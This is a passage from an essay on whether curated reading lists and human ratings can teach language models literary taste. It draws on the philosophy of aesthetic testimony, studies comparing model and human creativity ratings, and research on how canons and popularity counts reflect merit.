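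Chiang's other argument is that a prompt leaves most of a story's choices to the program. He estimates that a story of ten thousand words takes about ten thousand choices, and that somebody who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred of them. A reading list doesn't change that proportion, but it does change whose earlier choices the program draws on. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the program combines those choices. It might average them if the list has many writers, or produce an imitation if it has only one.

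### Whether creativity needs an agent

*LLMs and Literature* replies to Chiang that a sunset over a lake can move people even though nobody intended anything by it. That is a fair point about beauty, but it may not apply to creativity. Paul and Stokes, who also use the example of a sunset, say that if someone called it creative, we would think the person was talking nonsense, because no agent made it. According to Pearson and colleagues, who collect these arguments, the usual explanation is that "creative" is a word of praise, and people deserve praise only for things they are responsible for.

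Pearson and colleagues argue for dropping conscious intention as a requirement for creativity, partly because people, including experts, increasingly call AI creative while denying that it has intentions. They show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because the phrase also appears in denials that AI is creative, and it can just be a name for software that makes pictures. Their better argument is that many artists have no clear idea of what they are making until they have made it, and cannot explain afterwards how they did it. A strict requirement of conscious intention would exclude some of these artists' best work.

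Pearson and colleagues borrow an alternative from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and not by accident, even if the player didn't intend that harmony. Training tunes a neural network in a similar sense, as upbringing and experience tuned Neil Young. On this view, a reading list is a set of tuning instructions, and lived experience is only one way of getting in tune. A single good result is weak evidence of the creative ability they require, so they would infer it from repeated success, from variety that is neither mechanical nor random, or from an explanation of how the work came about. Knowing that somebody had designed the system to do creative work would also count, and a system could meet all of these criteria without feeling anything.

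Output alignment requires only that readers admire a story, and they can do so without thinking that anyone deserves credit for it. The argument from praise may therefore well be right about who deserves credit without being an objection to output alignment.

### Taking other people's word about art

Philosophers of art have long discussed a human version of the model's situation. Someone who has only read glowing reviews of a film can say that it is supposed to be beautiful, but it sounds wrong for them to say "it's beautiful." Richard Wollheim gave the classic explanation in *Art and Its Objects* (1980). Under his acquaintance principle, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and people can pass them on to one another only within very narrow limits.

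Philosophers who broadly agree with Wollheim are known as pessimists about aesthetic testimony. Robert Hopkins (2011), in *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, separates two kinds of pessimism. One holds that testimony cannot give anyone knowledge of a work's value. The other, which he prefers, holds that testimony can make this knowledge available, but that a further rule makes it illegitimate to form a belief that way. Optimists think that testimony about art works much like testimony about anything else. Aaron Meskin (2004), in *Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that where it fails, it does so because so many people who talk about art are unreliable. Jon Robson has defended optimism at book length. Ordinary behaviour seems to support optimism, since people regularly choose novels and films on recommendation and usually think they have learned something about them.

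Premise 2 can survive most of this dispute. If Hopkins is right, verdicts do carry information, and his rule limits what people may believe, not what a program may calculate. A curator can reduce Meskin's difficulty by choosing good judges and averaging their scores. The premise would fail only if verdicts carried no information for someone without first-hand experience, which is hard to reconcile with the panel results. One professional writer's scores for a set of stories predict another's fairly well, so anyone who has seen the first writer's scores knows something about the stories.

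The model also differs from a person who has only read the reviews because it has the text of the new work, which it must judge using verdicts on other works. Frank Sibley argued in 1959 that no list of plain features can guarantee that something is graceful or delicate, and that people have to see it for themselves. If he is right, nobody could write the curator's taste down as a checklist. But a neural network doesn't need a checklist. It may pick up regularities that no critic could state, though only testing can show whether it does.

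In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) explains why people might refuse to defer to others about art even though they want to judge correctly. He thinks engaging with art is much like solving a puzzle, where the solver tries to find the right answer but would spoil the exercise by looking it up, because the value is in working it out. A model that gets nothing out of engaging with a poem can defer without losing anything, but if Nguyen is right, the correct verdict is not the main thing people want from the poem.

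Knowing that a work is good is different from appreciating it or making a good one. Someone who has never heard Beethoven's late quartets can know from musicians' testimony that they are great. But testimony cannot supply appreciation, which means hearing the greatness in the music, although a good critic can tell a listener where to pay attention.

Being able to predict verdicts helps a writer only indirectly. A writer who can't reliably write well could produce a hundred drafts and keep the one with the best predicted verdict. Suppose the drafts' true quality and the predictions both follow bell curves. The best of a hundred drafts is then typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the predictions correlate with true quality at ρ, the chosen draft will on average be 2.5 × ρ standard deviations above average. With ρ at 0.5, that is 1.25, a level that only about one draft in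 ten reaches. With ρ at 0.07, it is less than 0.2, which hardly justifies writing a hundred drafts. Even a perfect judge can only choose among the drafts that exist, so if the writer never produces anything original, the chosen draft won't be original either.

### Untrained models as judges

How large ρ is for existing models is an empirical question, and several studies from 2026 bear on it. They all used general-purpose models with no special training on ratings, so the results show what a model picks up from ordinary training. (Reward models, which do train on ratings, are a separate matter.)

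The most favourable result comes from *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*. Three trained people and six models rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average rating correlated with the people's at 0.50, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

The researchers also asked the models how much each of 26 standards matters in judging creativity. Earlier research had found that people use all 26. Taken together, the models treated 17 as important. They agreed with people most closely about novelty and also gave weight to whether an idea is enjoyable or artistic. They gave little weight to an idea's social setting, such as whether it has a well-known brand or is in fashion.

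A further experiment tested whether this carried over into actual ratings. Nearly 1,200 people each rated one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and the models rated all 15. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about, for example, the brand or how fashionable the product was. The extra sentence significantly raised people's creativity ratings but barely changed the models' ratings.

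This gap has little to do with bodies or feelings, since a model could easily learn from text that people admire famous brands. The researchers suggest that writers often give novelty as the reason for calling something creative, whereas status influences people without their mentioning it. If so, a model that learns from what people write about creativity will miss some of what influences their judgments, and it would learn those judgments better from actual ratings. But a curator might not want the model to treat status as a sign of creativity, because a product doesn't become more original when someone adds that it is fashionable.

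Tutone and colleagues got much worse results with short stories. They collected 441 evaluations of their 200 stories from 115 people, and had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate the same stories. On the stories by people, the model's ratings and the human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. (They used Kendall's measure, which usually gives lower figures than the correlations elsewhere in this section.)

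Llama also strongly favored stories by other models and gave every one of them 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and value. People's creativity ratings did not differ significantly between the models' stories (3.27 on average) and the human ones (3.16). Llama's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from people's. They correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, while people's correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and value.

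One of the human results is awkward for Holyoak and Kirsch. Tutone and colleagues asked readers to rate the authenticity of stories, explained as a genuine, personal voice and a heartfelt style. Without knowing who had written what, readers gave the models' stories 3.50 and the human stories 3.27, a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that models write more authentically than people do, because the human stories were amateur work from Reddit and about nine in ten readers were native speakers of Italian, for whom the website also offered machine translations. But it does show that readers can find a heartfelt voice in a text that no person put any feeling into.

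### Missing experience or human disagreement

In the Persian study, Modarres and colleagues had seven models rate the texts using the same instructions as the students. The models agreed least with the students on the qualities that sound most like matters of feeling. On the 100 texts by people, the models' scores correlated with the students' average at 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion, and only 0.07 for attractiveness.

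The models' failure on the qualities where experience seems to matter may reflect disagreement among the students rather than the models' lack of experience. If the students disagreed most about those qualities, there was less for any judge to predict. The study reports how reliable the students' averages were, so the last column of the table corrects each correlation for random error in those averages. The correction is approximate because the reliabilities cover all 200 texts, while the correlations cover only the 100 written by people.

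| Quality | Reliability of the students' average | Models' correlation with it | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Overall creativity | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Disagreement among the students doesn't explain the pattern. They agreed as much about attractiveness as about originality, yet the models tracked originality and almost entirely missed attractiveness. Emotion is also below the rest after the correction, but by a smaller margin.

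Missing experience remains a possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the details very well either. The instructions defined attractiveness as harmony between word choice, rhythm, imagery and tone, and judging that seems to depend more on a feel for Persian than on having a body. The models also did worse on attractiveness than they could have by reusing their own originality scores. The students' scores for the two qualities correlated at 0.56, so copying a model's originality score for attractiveness would have given an expected correlation of around 0.2 (0.40 × 0.56), three times what the models achieved. The models seem to have judged attractiveness by a different standard from the students.

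How the models were asked also made a difference. When Modarres and colleagues had models choose the more attractive of two texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices correlated with the students' preferences at 0.34. Claude had no more experience of life when comparing texts than when scoring them one at a time, so experience can't explain the difference. On other qualities, rewording the questions changed Claude's answers so much that its new fluency scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones, and such inconsistency limits how closely its scores can match anyone else's.

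For the short stories, human disagreement probably explains more. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If two of these readers agreed as weakly as two students judging stories in Kaufman and colleagues' research, with a correlation of about 0.10, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.2. Even a perfect judge's scores would then correlate with that average at no more than about 0.44. But disagreement cannot explain Llama's preference for stories by models, because that preference appears in averages over a hundred stories, where individual readers' quirks largely cancel out.

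None of these studies isolates the effect of experience, because models differ from people in too many other ways. A cleaner test would compare readers who have lost a parent with readers who haven't. Both groups would rate the same stories about bereavement, and so would a model. If the two groups ranked the stories alike, lack of bereavement would be unlikely to explain the model's errors. If they ranked them differently, a curator would have to decide whose ratings to use for the reading list.

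## What a canon records

When groups of readers disagree, a curator might hope to avoid choosing between them by turning to the canon, the works that generations of readers have admired. The canon is one of the two records that premise 3 relies on, along with popularity. How well the canon indicates merit depends on how works enter it and why they stay.

### How a work enters and stays

A work usually has to find a publisher and reviewers, and perhaps win a prize, before it can become canonical. Anthologies, courses, reprints and translations then keep it in front of readers. Quality is presumably only one of the factors at every step.

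Publication favours work that suits a book. Arnold Krupat wrote in *Critical Inquiry* in autumn 1983 that Native American literature had barely begun to enter general anthologies and courses on American writing. Much of that literature is oral, and by Krupat's account scholars only began the work needed to recognise it for what it was in the 1950s and 1960s. A 2015 post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog points out a similar bias in the debate over Stanford University's course on Western culture, where all sides assumed that a work worth studying was a printed book.

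Reputations also depend on what critics believe. In the same issue of *Critical Inquiry*, Jerome McGann asks why Christina Rossetti, whom late Victorians counted among the most important living English poets, later lost her standing. She made her name in the 1860s and 1870s, when a movement that expected Christ's imminent return was at its height. The movement faded, and the critics who later decided which religious verse mattered came from other Christian traditions. McGann's explanation covers only one poet, and other explanations are possible, but if his is right, Rossetti's reputation fell without any change in her poems.

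The Pulitzer Prize for fiction and the National Book Award are largely for American authors, and their juries choose among books that publishers submit. An anthology editor has limited space, which favours poems and short stories over long novels. A teacher has to choose books that fit the course's subject and can be taught in the weeks available. Publishers reprint what they expect to sell, and a place on a popular syllabus brings new buyers every year.

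Translation needs a willing translator, and some kinds of writing appeal less to foreign audiences. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), remarks that French and English audiences did not enjoy Terence's Roman comedy *Andria* because the woman at the center of the plot never appears on stage. Readers abroad judge the translator's work along with the author's. John Ogilby, whom Hume uses as an example of a bad poet, translated Homer.

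Each step limits the next. Anthologists mostly choose among works that are still in print, and teachers choose largely from what anthologists and publishers offer them. If a work drops out early for a bad reason, later judges rarely reconsider it, however good their judgment is.

### Hume's joint verdict

Hume gives the classic reason for trusting the canon anyway. He accepts that beauty is a feeling in people and not a quality in objects. But he argues that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to producing that feeling, and that some people are better than others at detecting them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both think it is good, but one tastes a hint of leather and the other tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

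Hume says a true judge of art has good sense and delicate perception, has practised judging and comparing many works, and is free from prejudice. Such people are rare, and their "joint verdict" is the standard of taste. Hume admits that the question of where to find them is embarrassing. Part of his answer is that time helps correct mistaken judgments. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but foreigners and later generations do not share the prejudice and see the faults. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London.

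This resembles averaging a panel's scores, with the prejudices of different ages cancelling out. But that works only if the prejudices are independent, which is why judges in the Consensual Assessment Technique may not confer. Each generation that judged Homer, however, knew what earlier ones had thought of him. Hume writes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty until somebody points it out to them, and that every convert to a great poet causes another conversion. A mistaken enthusiasm could spread in the same way, so two thousand years of praise may contain much less independent judgement than it seems to.

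One of Hume's own examples now looks wrong. He thought that ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has a much safer place in the canon than anything by Addison. A defender of Hume can fairly reply that time corrected the mistake, as his theory predicts, but a curator has to make the list now, without knowing which of today's rankings will look as wrong in 250 years.

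Hume did not expect complete agreement even from true judges. A reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no standard for settling such differences. They are no great problem for a reading list, which can include all three.

### Two rival explanations of survival

In *Contingencies of Value*, the critic Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1988) explains Homer's survival differently. She argues that works survive through continuous interaction between the text, changing circumstances and the ways a culture selects and passes things on, rather than because powerful institutions conspire to keep them alive or because isolated readers in each generation rediscover the same timeless virtues. She likens this to the survival of species. A species that survives has suited its surroundings, but that doesn't make it better than one that died out. A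 surviving poem also changes its surroundings. People quote, teach and imitate it, and later readers learn from it what a good poem should be like, so its survival helps produce the value it seems to prove.

Smith goes further and treats a work's features as products of readers' interactions with it. *University of Alberta's Smith 1988*, a summary and critique of her book, accepts that real readers interpret texts very differently but argues that a text's formal features persistently influence how they read. It adds that if readers' existing interests always controlled their reading, no text could strike them as strange.

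Hume's best reply to Smith is that Homer has suited very different surroundings. Pagan Greeks, Christian scholars and secular students largely rejected one another's values, but they all kept the poems. Charles Altieri (1983), in *An Idea and Ideal of a Literary Canon*, similarly writes that some canonical works have the power to transcend "any single structure of social interest". Smith's theory allows for this. According to the University of Alberta's *Herrnstein Smith & Fish vs. Dasenbrock*, a set of notes on her book, she grants that lasting works tend to be rich in information and to appeal to different kinds of people, but she denies that this makes them the best by some permanent standard. Premise 3 does not need a permanent standard, and a model might at least find that kind of richness in a text.

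The notes also record Smith's claim that canonical works tend to support the established order and would not survive if they radically undercut it. They list Wordsworth's *Lyrical Ballads* and Shelley's *Prometheus Unbound* as counterexamples. Shelley's play celebrates the overthrow of a tyrant god, and universities have taught it for generations. Smith might answer that the play no longer threatened anyone by the time universities taught it.

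The literary historian John Guillory argues that schools do most of the selecting. *Allegories of Multiculturalism* (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2013) summarizes the argument of his 1993 book *Cultural Capital*. Guillory calls the canon an "imaginary totality" because nobody has read all of it or produced a complete list that everyone accepts. People actually encounter a syllabus, and a teacher who leaves a work off it is not judging against that work. Students know the selected works are esteemed before reading them, and so encounter them "first as canonical, as cultural capital", meaning knowledge that marks its owner as educated.

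The blog's author objects that Guillory neglects education outside schools, such as public libraries and *Great Books of the Western World*, a set of classics that Encyclopaedia Britannica published for general readers. If people study Aristotle at home without pursuing a degree, the school's power to confer status cannot be the whole reason they value him. A commenter correctly replies that society gives such readers little credit, but that doesn't explain why they read him.

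Guillory's theory also explains why schools have a canon better than it explains why that canon contains one epic and not another. Smith denies that institutions alone decide which works become canonical. The theories of Hume and his critics could all be partly true, and researchers can test part of their disagreement by studying whether people like canonical works because the works are good or because they keep seeing them.

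### Does exposure make the canon?

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), James Cutting tested whether this effect helps keep paintings in the canon.

Caillebotte was a rich painter who bought his friends' work and left his collection to the French state when he died in 1894. After years of negotiation, the state took 38 works and turned down the rest, partly because it had nowhere to hang them. Cutting matched 66 pictures from the collection with 66 others, each by the same artist and similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries for reproductions of all 132 and found 4,232 in 980 books.

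Cutting showed the pairs of pictures to 166 students, who chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. They said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, and students who visited museums or had studied art history showed the same preference as the rest. The preference tended to be stronger when the difference in how often books reproduced the two pictures was larger, with a correlation of 0.54. Two later groups of adults chose the more reproduced picture 57% and 58% of the time.

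None of this shows that exposure causes the preference, because books may reproduce the better pictures. So Cutting also tested 63 children at a Montessori school, mostly aged six to nine, who would have seen little Impressionist art. They chose the more reproduced picture 51% of the time, about chance, and seemed to go for bright colours. The chance result fits his theory, but it also fits Hume's, since children have had no practice in judging paintings.

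His last study is better evidence, because he changed the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed students a few pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, he showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. The 116 students who took the final test chose the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study. The paintings were the same, so their quality can't explain the change. Differences between the two classes, which were two years apart, might partly explain it, but the shift went in the same direction for 41 of the 51 pairs.

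Cutting's data also show how a single decision can affect a canon for a century. In the 1890s the state chose the pictures from Caillebotte's collection that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. These appeared in books about 50 times each on average, and the others from the collection about 10 times. Students liked the Orsay pictures somewhat more, but the difference disappeared once Cutting allowed for how often books reproduced them. The state may have picked the best works, as one art historian thinks it mostly did. Cutting rejects the idea that viewers simply recognise quality, but his experiments can't rule it out in general, because he mostly compared good paintings with other good paintings by the same artist.

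In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the quality is much lower. They chose Thomas Kinkade, a very popular American painter whom critics despise, and John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian whose landscapes have roughly similar subjects and colours. Over seven weeks, 57 students saw some of the paintings in class more often than others. They then rated how much they liked each of 60 pictures on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

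Accounts of the result for Millais differ. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), a press release, reports no significant change, while Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, says in University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* that people liked the Millais paintings more. Either way, exposure did not make people like everything more. Meskin compares Kinkade's work to a badly made beer, whose faults become obvious after a few drinks. Hume similarly wrote that a florid and superficial kind of beauty pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste".

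The study compares only one supposedly bad painter with one good one, and Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* points out that more of the students had heard of Millais. A follow-up could easily become circular. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), Meskin and colleagues explain that they considered using Armen Eloyan as another bad painter but dropped him when they began to like his pictures more, which by their own criterion meant he probably wasn't bad. If researchers drop every supposedly bad artist whose work people like more with exposure, the experiment can only confirm their theory.

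The two sets of results are compatible. Exposure changed which of two Monets people preferred, but it didn't make them like Kinkade. Hume similarly thought it plausible that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, but absurd when they are as far apart as Ogilby and Milton. If books are like paintings in this respect, a place in the canon is decent evidence that a work is not bad, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a similar work outside it. Books may well differ, since seeing a slide takes two seconds and reading a novel takes days.

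### Whether canonical books read differently

If selection had nothing to do with the text, canonical books should read much like other books. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) looked for differences among 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They counted 618 as canonical because the author appears in a Norton anthology or is among the thousand most assigned on English literature syllabuses, or because the book is a Penguin Classic. They also marked novels by Nobel laureates, novels longlisted for two American prizes, and bestsellers.

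They measured features of each novel, including the variety of its vocabulary, the difficulty of its sentences, the rise and fall of positive and negative language, and how well GPT-2, an early language model, could predict the text. They then trained a classifier to tell each group from an equal number of other novels, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Group | Novels | Correctly classified | How the group tends to differ |
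|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 618 | 75% | Hardest to read, many nouns, hard to predict |
| By Nobel laureates | 85 | 76% | Hard to read, hard to predict |
| Prize longlists | 144 | 65% | Hard to read, many nouns |
| Bestsellers | 228 | 68% | Easy to read, easy to predict |
| Goodreads average above 3.8 | 4,680 | 64% | Easy to predict |

The classifier often confused canonical, Nobel and longlisted novels with one another, which suggests that these groups share a style. Ted Underwood and Jordan Sellers had earlier found something similar in nineteenth-century poetry, where a volume's words alone were a good indication of whether a prestigious magazine had reviewed it.

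Only about 7% of the novels are canonical, so if the classifier kept its 75% accuracy across the whole collection, fewer than one in five of the books it picked out would be canonical. Some of its success may also come from recognising authors. The 618 canonical novels are by only 163 people, and a classifier that has learned from four novels by Henry James is more likely to classify a fifth correctly.

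Still, the canon is not a random sample of novels, which is evidence that a novel's text affects whether it survives. The textual differences may not reflect merit, though. Guillory could argue that schools prefer difficult books because those are the ones that need teaching. Long sentences and unpredictable wording might come with whatever makes a novel great, or they might just make it useful for a seminar. Bestsellers and canonical novels also differ from other novels in nearly opposite ways, so a curator who mixes the two would give the model examples that pull its style in different directions.

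### Survivors as training data

A canon used as a bare list contains only successes. Smith's 1983 essay in *Critical Inquiry* shows why this matters. The critic Northrop Frye had written that any critic would find Milton more rewarding to work with than Richard Blackmore, a forgotten writer of epics. Smith answers that this depends on the critic's task, since someone studying how eighteenth-century England separated canonical poems from the rest needs Blackmore just as much. A model that has to learn the difference between a great epic and a dull one also needs examples of both. Its pretraining data probably included plenty of dull writing, but without labels marking it as dull.

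Adding everything outside the canon as examples of failure would not solve this. Bizzoni and colleagues point out that their collection includes authors such as Tolkien, Philip K. Dick and Agatha Christie, and that well-known books of this kind can have none of the marks of quality they use. The collection favours novels that many libraries hold, so even its ordinary books have been through some selection. Works may also be missing from the canon without anyone having rejected them, as Guillory says of the syllabus.

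To estimate roughly how much an imperfect canon would leave out, suppose that it contains 1% of all books, that whatever gets a book into it correlates with merit at 0.5, and that both follow bell curves. A typical canonical book would then be better than about nine in ten of all books, which makes the canon a reasonable source of good examples. But it would contain only about one in eight of the best 1%, so training a model to avoid whatever is outside the canon would teach it to avoid most of the best books.

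The omissions would also follow a pattern. Bizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has few authors from outside the English-speaking world. A curator who draws on English-language anthologies and syllabuses will have the same bias, and will find little from cultures whose literature is mainly oral. A list limited to works admired for a century would also exclude everything from the last hundred years, so a model trained on it would learn a good deal about how people used to write along with how to write well. Newer works would have to come from prizes and syllabuses, where there has been less time to correct mistakes.

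A list of titles also leaves out the reasons for choosing them. Teachers may assign one novel for its prose, another because it started a genre, and a third because it fits a course on empire. Some books get in because of who wrote them. Bizzoni and colleagues, for example, count all of an author's novels as canonical if the author appears in the Norton anthology. Even a deserving work has parts that nobody admires. Hume thought that Ariosto, the Italian poet of *Orlando Furioso*, charms readers with clear, forceful language and endless invention, despite improbable stories that he keeps interrupting. A model trained to predict the text of the poem has to learn to predict the interruptions as well.

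## What popularity records

Premise 3 also relies on records of popularity, which seem to avoid some of the canon's faults. Readers can upvote a story that nobody has taught or reprinted, and a million readers have more varied tastes than a prize jury. But later readers of a bestseller usually know that it is popular and may have picked it up for that reason, so a count of a million readers can reflect far fewer than a million independent judgements.

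It is hard to tell how much early choices affect later ones, because each book has only one history. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter novel, which might mean that its success was partly luck or that publishers are bad at spotting what people want. To find out which, we would have to rerun history several times.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The researchers left out bands that had toured widely, and neither a college radio DJ nor a pop music editor recognised any of the rest.

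A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The songs appeared in a grid in random order the first time, and in a single column with the most downloaded at the top the second time.

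Each song's quality was measured by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts. A later article, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), calls this "appeal" instead, because it measures what a particular audience likes without seeing others' choices, which may not be the same as merit.

The counts strongly affected what people listened to. In the grid, a visitor had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the column, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

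The table shows what this did to the songs' success. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and would be 0 if every song had the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song had them all. The last column gives the average difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. (For the visitors who saw no counts, the researchers split the group in two at random and compared the halves.)

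| Layout | Download counts | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Grid | Visible | 0.35 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Column | Hidden | 0.20 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Column | Visible, most downloaded first | 0.51 | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1 percent, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

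*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. The counts influenced which songs visitors played, but once visitors had heard a song, the counts did not seem to affect whether they downloaded it.

### Two equally good stories

Honest judgements can add up to a misleading count. Suppose a website posts two equally good stories, A and B, each starting with one vote from its own writer. Each visitor opens one story, with a probability proportional to its votes so far, and half of the people who open either story upvote it.

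By chance, the first three votes from visitors all go to A. The probability of this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. A now has four votes and B has one, so A has a 4/5 chance of getting the next vote. On average, A's share stays at 80% from then on, so when the two stories have 1,000 votes between them, A will have about 800 on average. After those first three votes, A has about a 94% chance of finishing ahead.

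Every visitor in this example who upvotes a story has read it and liked it, and nobody copies anyone else's opinion. But about 1,600 people opened A and only about 400 opened B, so a curator who sees only the votes will conclude that A is much better. If the curator also knows how many people opened each story, they can divide its votes by that number and find that the two stories are equally good.

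The size of the gap depends on how closely visitors follow the votes. If they follow the votes half as closely, so that a story with 80% of the past votes gets 65% of the next ones, A's expected total is about 522 out of 1,000. If visitors ignore the votes, A's expected lead stays at three votes.

### What an undeserved first rating does

On a real site, a visible score might also change what people think of a text after they read it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested this on a news site similar to Reddit. In a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments, they gave randomly chosen comments an artificially good or bad initial rating and compared them with the rest.

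According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a boosted rating was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. Comments with an artificially lowered rating attracted more negative votes, but also positive votes from people who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team concluded at least part of the boost came from people changing their opinions. They had followed the same users over time and found little evidence that the boost attracted more generous voters. This differs from Krumme and colleagues' result for songs, perhaps because voting on a comment takes less thought than deciding to keep a song.

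It is unclear how far the result applies to fiction. Herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". A short story could resemble either group. A 25% boost is small compared with the difference between a story with ten upvotes and one with a thousand. For a reading list built on Reddit votes, such as LitBench, the boost would matter most when two stories' scores are close.

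### Whether good work recovers

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that early luck usually wears off. If he is right, a curator could wait until it does. An inferior work can keep its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose 15% of people would naturally prefer the worse of two songs, but by chance 95% of the first listeners choose it. If later listeners give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, about 55% of them will choose it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the song's overall share, so the next listeners feel less pressure to follow.

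Van de Rijt tested this on the Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the songs' quality better than the earlier ones did. In the grid layout, the average rank correlation with quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 that the same number of uninfluenced downloads would give. In the column layout, where influence was stronger, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the 0.75 expected without influence.

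Good work can even recover from being ranked falsely low, though not always. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let the worlds develop for a while and then reversed the rankings, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that the best song had overtaken the worst again among the later participants, by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

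He also ran a new experiment with seven pairs of pictures, pieces of music and texts, using enough people for the choices to settle. The option that people preferred when choosing independently won every time, even though it had started well behind. But in Music Lab, luck affected a song's popularity mainly through which songs people tried, and this experiment removed that kind of luck by showing everyone both options.

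Krumme and colleagues' simulations, which extended the column version of Music Lab from 2,500 plays to 100,000, are less encouraging. The simulated listeners found better songs over time, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays. But a song's share still differed between worlds by an average of 0.83 percentage points, compared with 0.005 when the counts were hidden. The simulation assumes that people keep following the counts in the same way, which may be too pessimistic.

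Both results could hold for published fiction. A famous novel that disappoints most of its readers will probably become less popular eventually, but an excellent novel can't become popular if nobody opens it. Stories on a site like Reddit also have little time to gain or lose popularity, because they usually get most of their votes soon after being posted.

### Who does the rating

Using average ratings instead of counts, like dividing the votes in the example by the number of people who opened each story, would not fully remove the effect of attention. Averages depend on who the readers are, and a work's success changes who reads it.

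University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* describes a 2014 study by the sociologists Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey, who followed the Goodreads ratings of 64 English-language books. Half had won an award and half had been shortlisted but lost. Over the two years after the award, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a star, according to Dawn's *The price of popularity*, while the losers' ratings barely moved.

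The likely reason is that prizes attract readers who would not normally choose that kind of book. Kovács and Sharkey predicted how much each book's readers would like it. Science 2.0 reports that the predictions were the same for winners and losers before the announcement, but lower for winners afterwards. Sharkey told Chicago Booth that the negative effect of winning disappeared once the researchers accounted for the change in readers' tastes and the rise in popularity.

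A prize increases the number of people who read a book and lowers its average rating, even though the text stays the same. A curator who ranks books by number of readers will therefore move the winner up, while one who ranks them by average rating will move it down. It would be fairer to compare ratings from before the award, or at least ratings from readers with similar tastes.

A whole site's ratings also reflect who uses it and when. *MajinBook* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025), a catalogue of more than half a million digital books, uses Goodreads ratings but describes them as a snapshot of reading preferences since 2006. Even the *Odyssey*'s rating therefore comes entirely from twenty-first-century readers. The paper also notes that researchers have found the site's users to be mostly white, female and centred on the United States, and that people may manipulate reviews.

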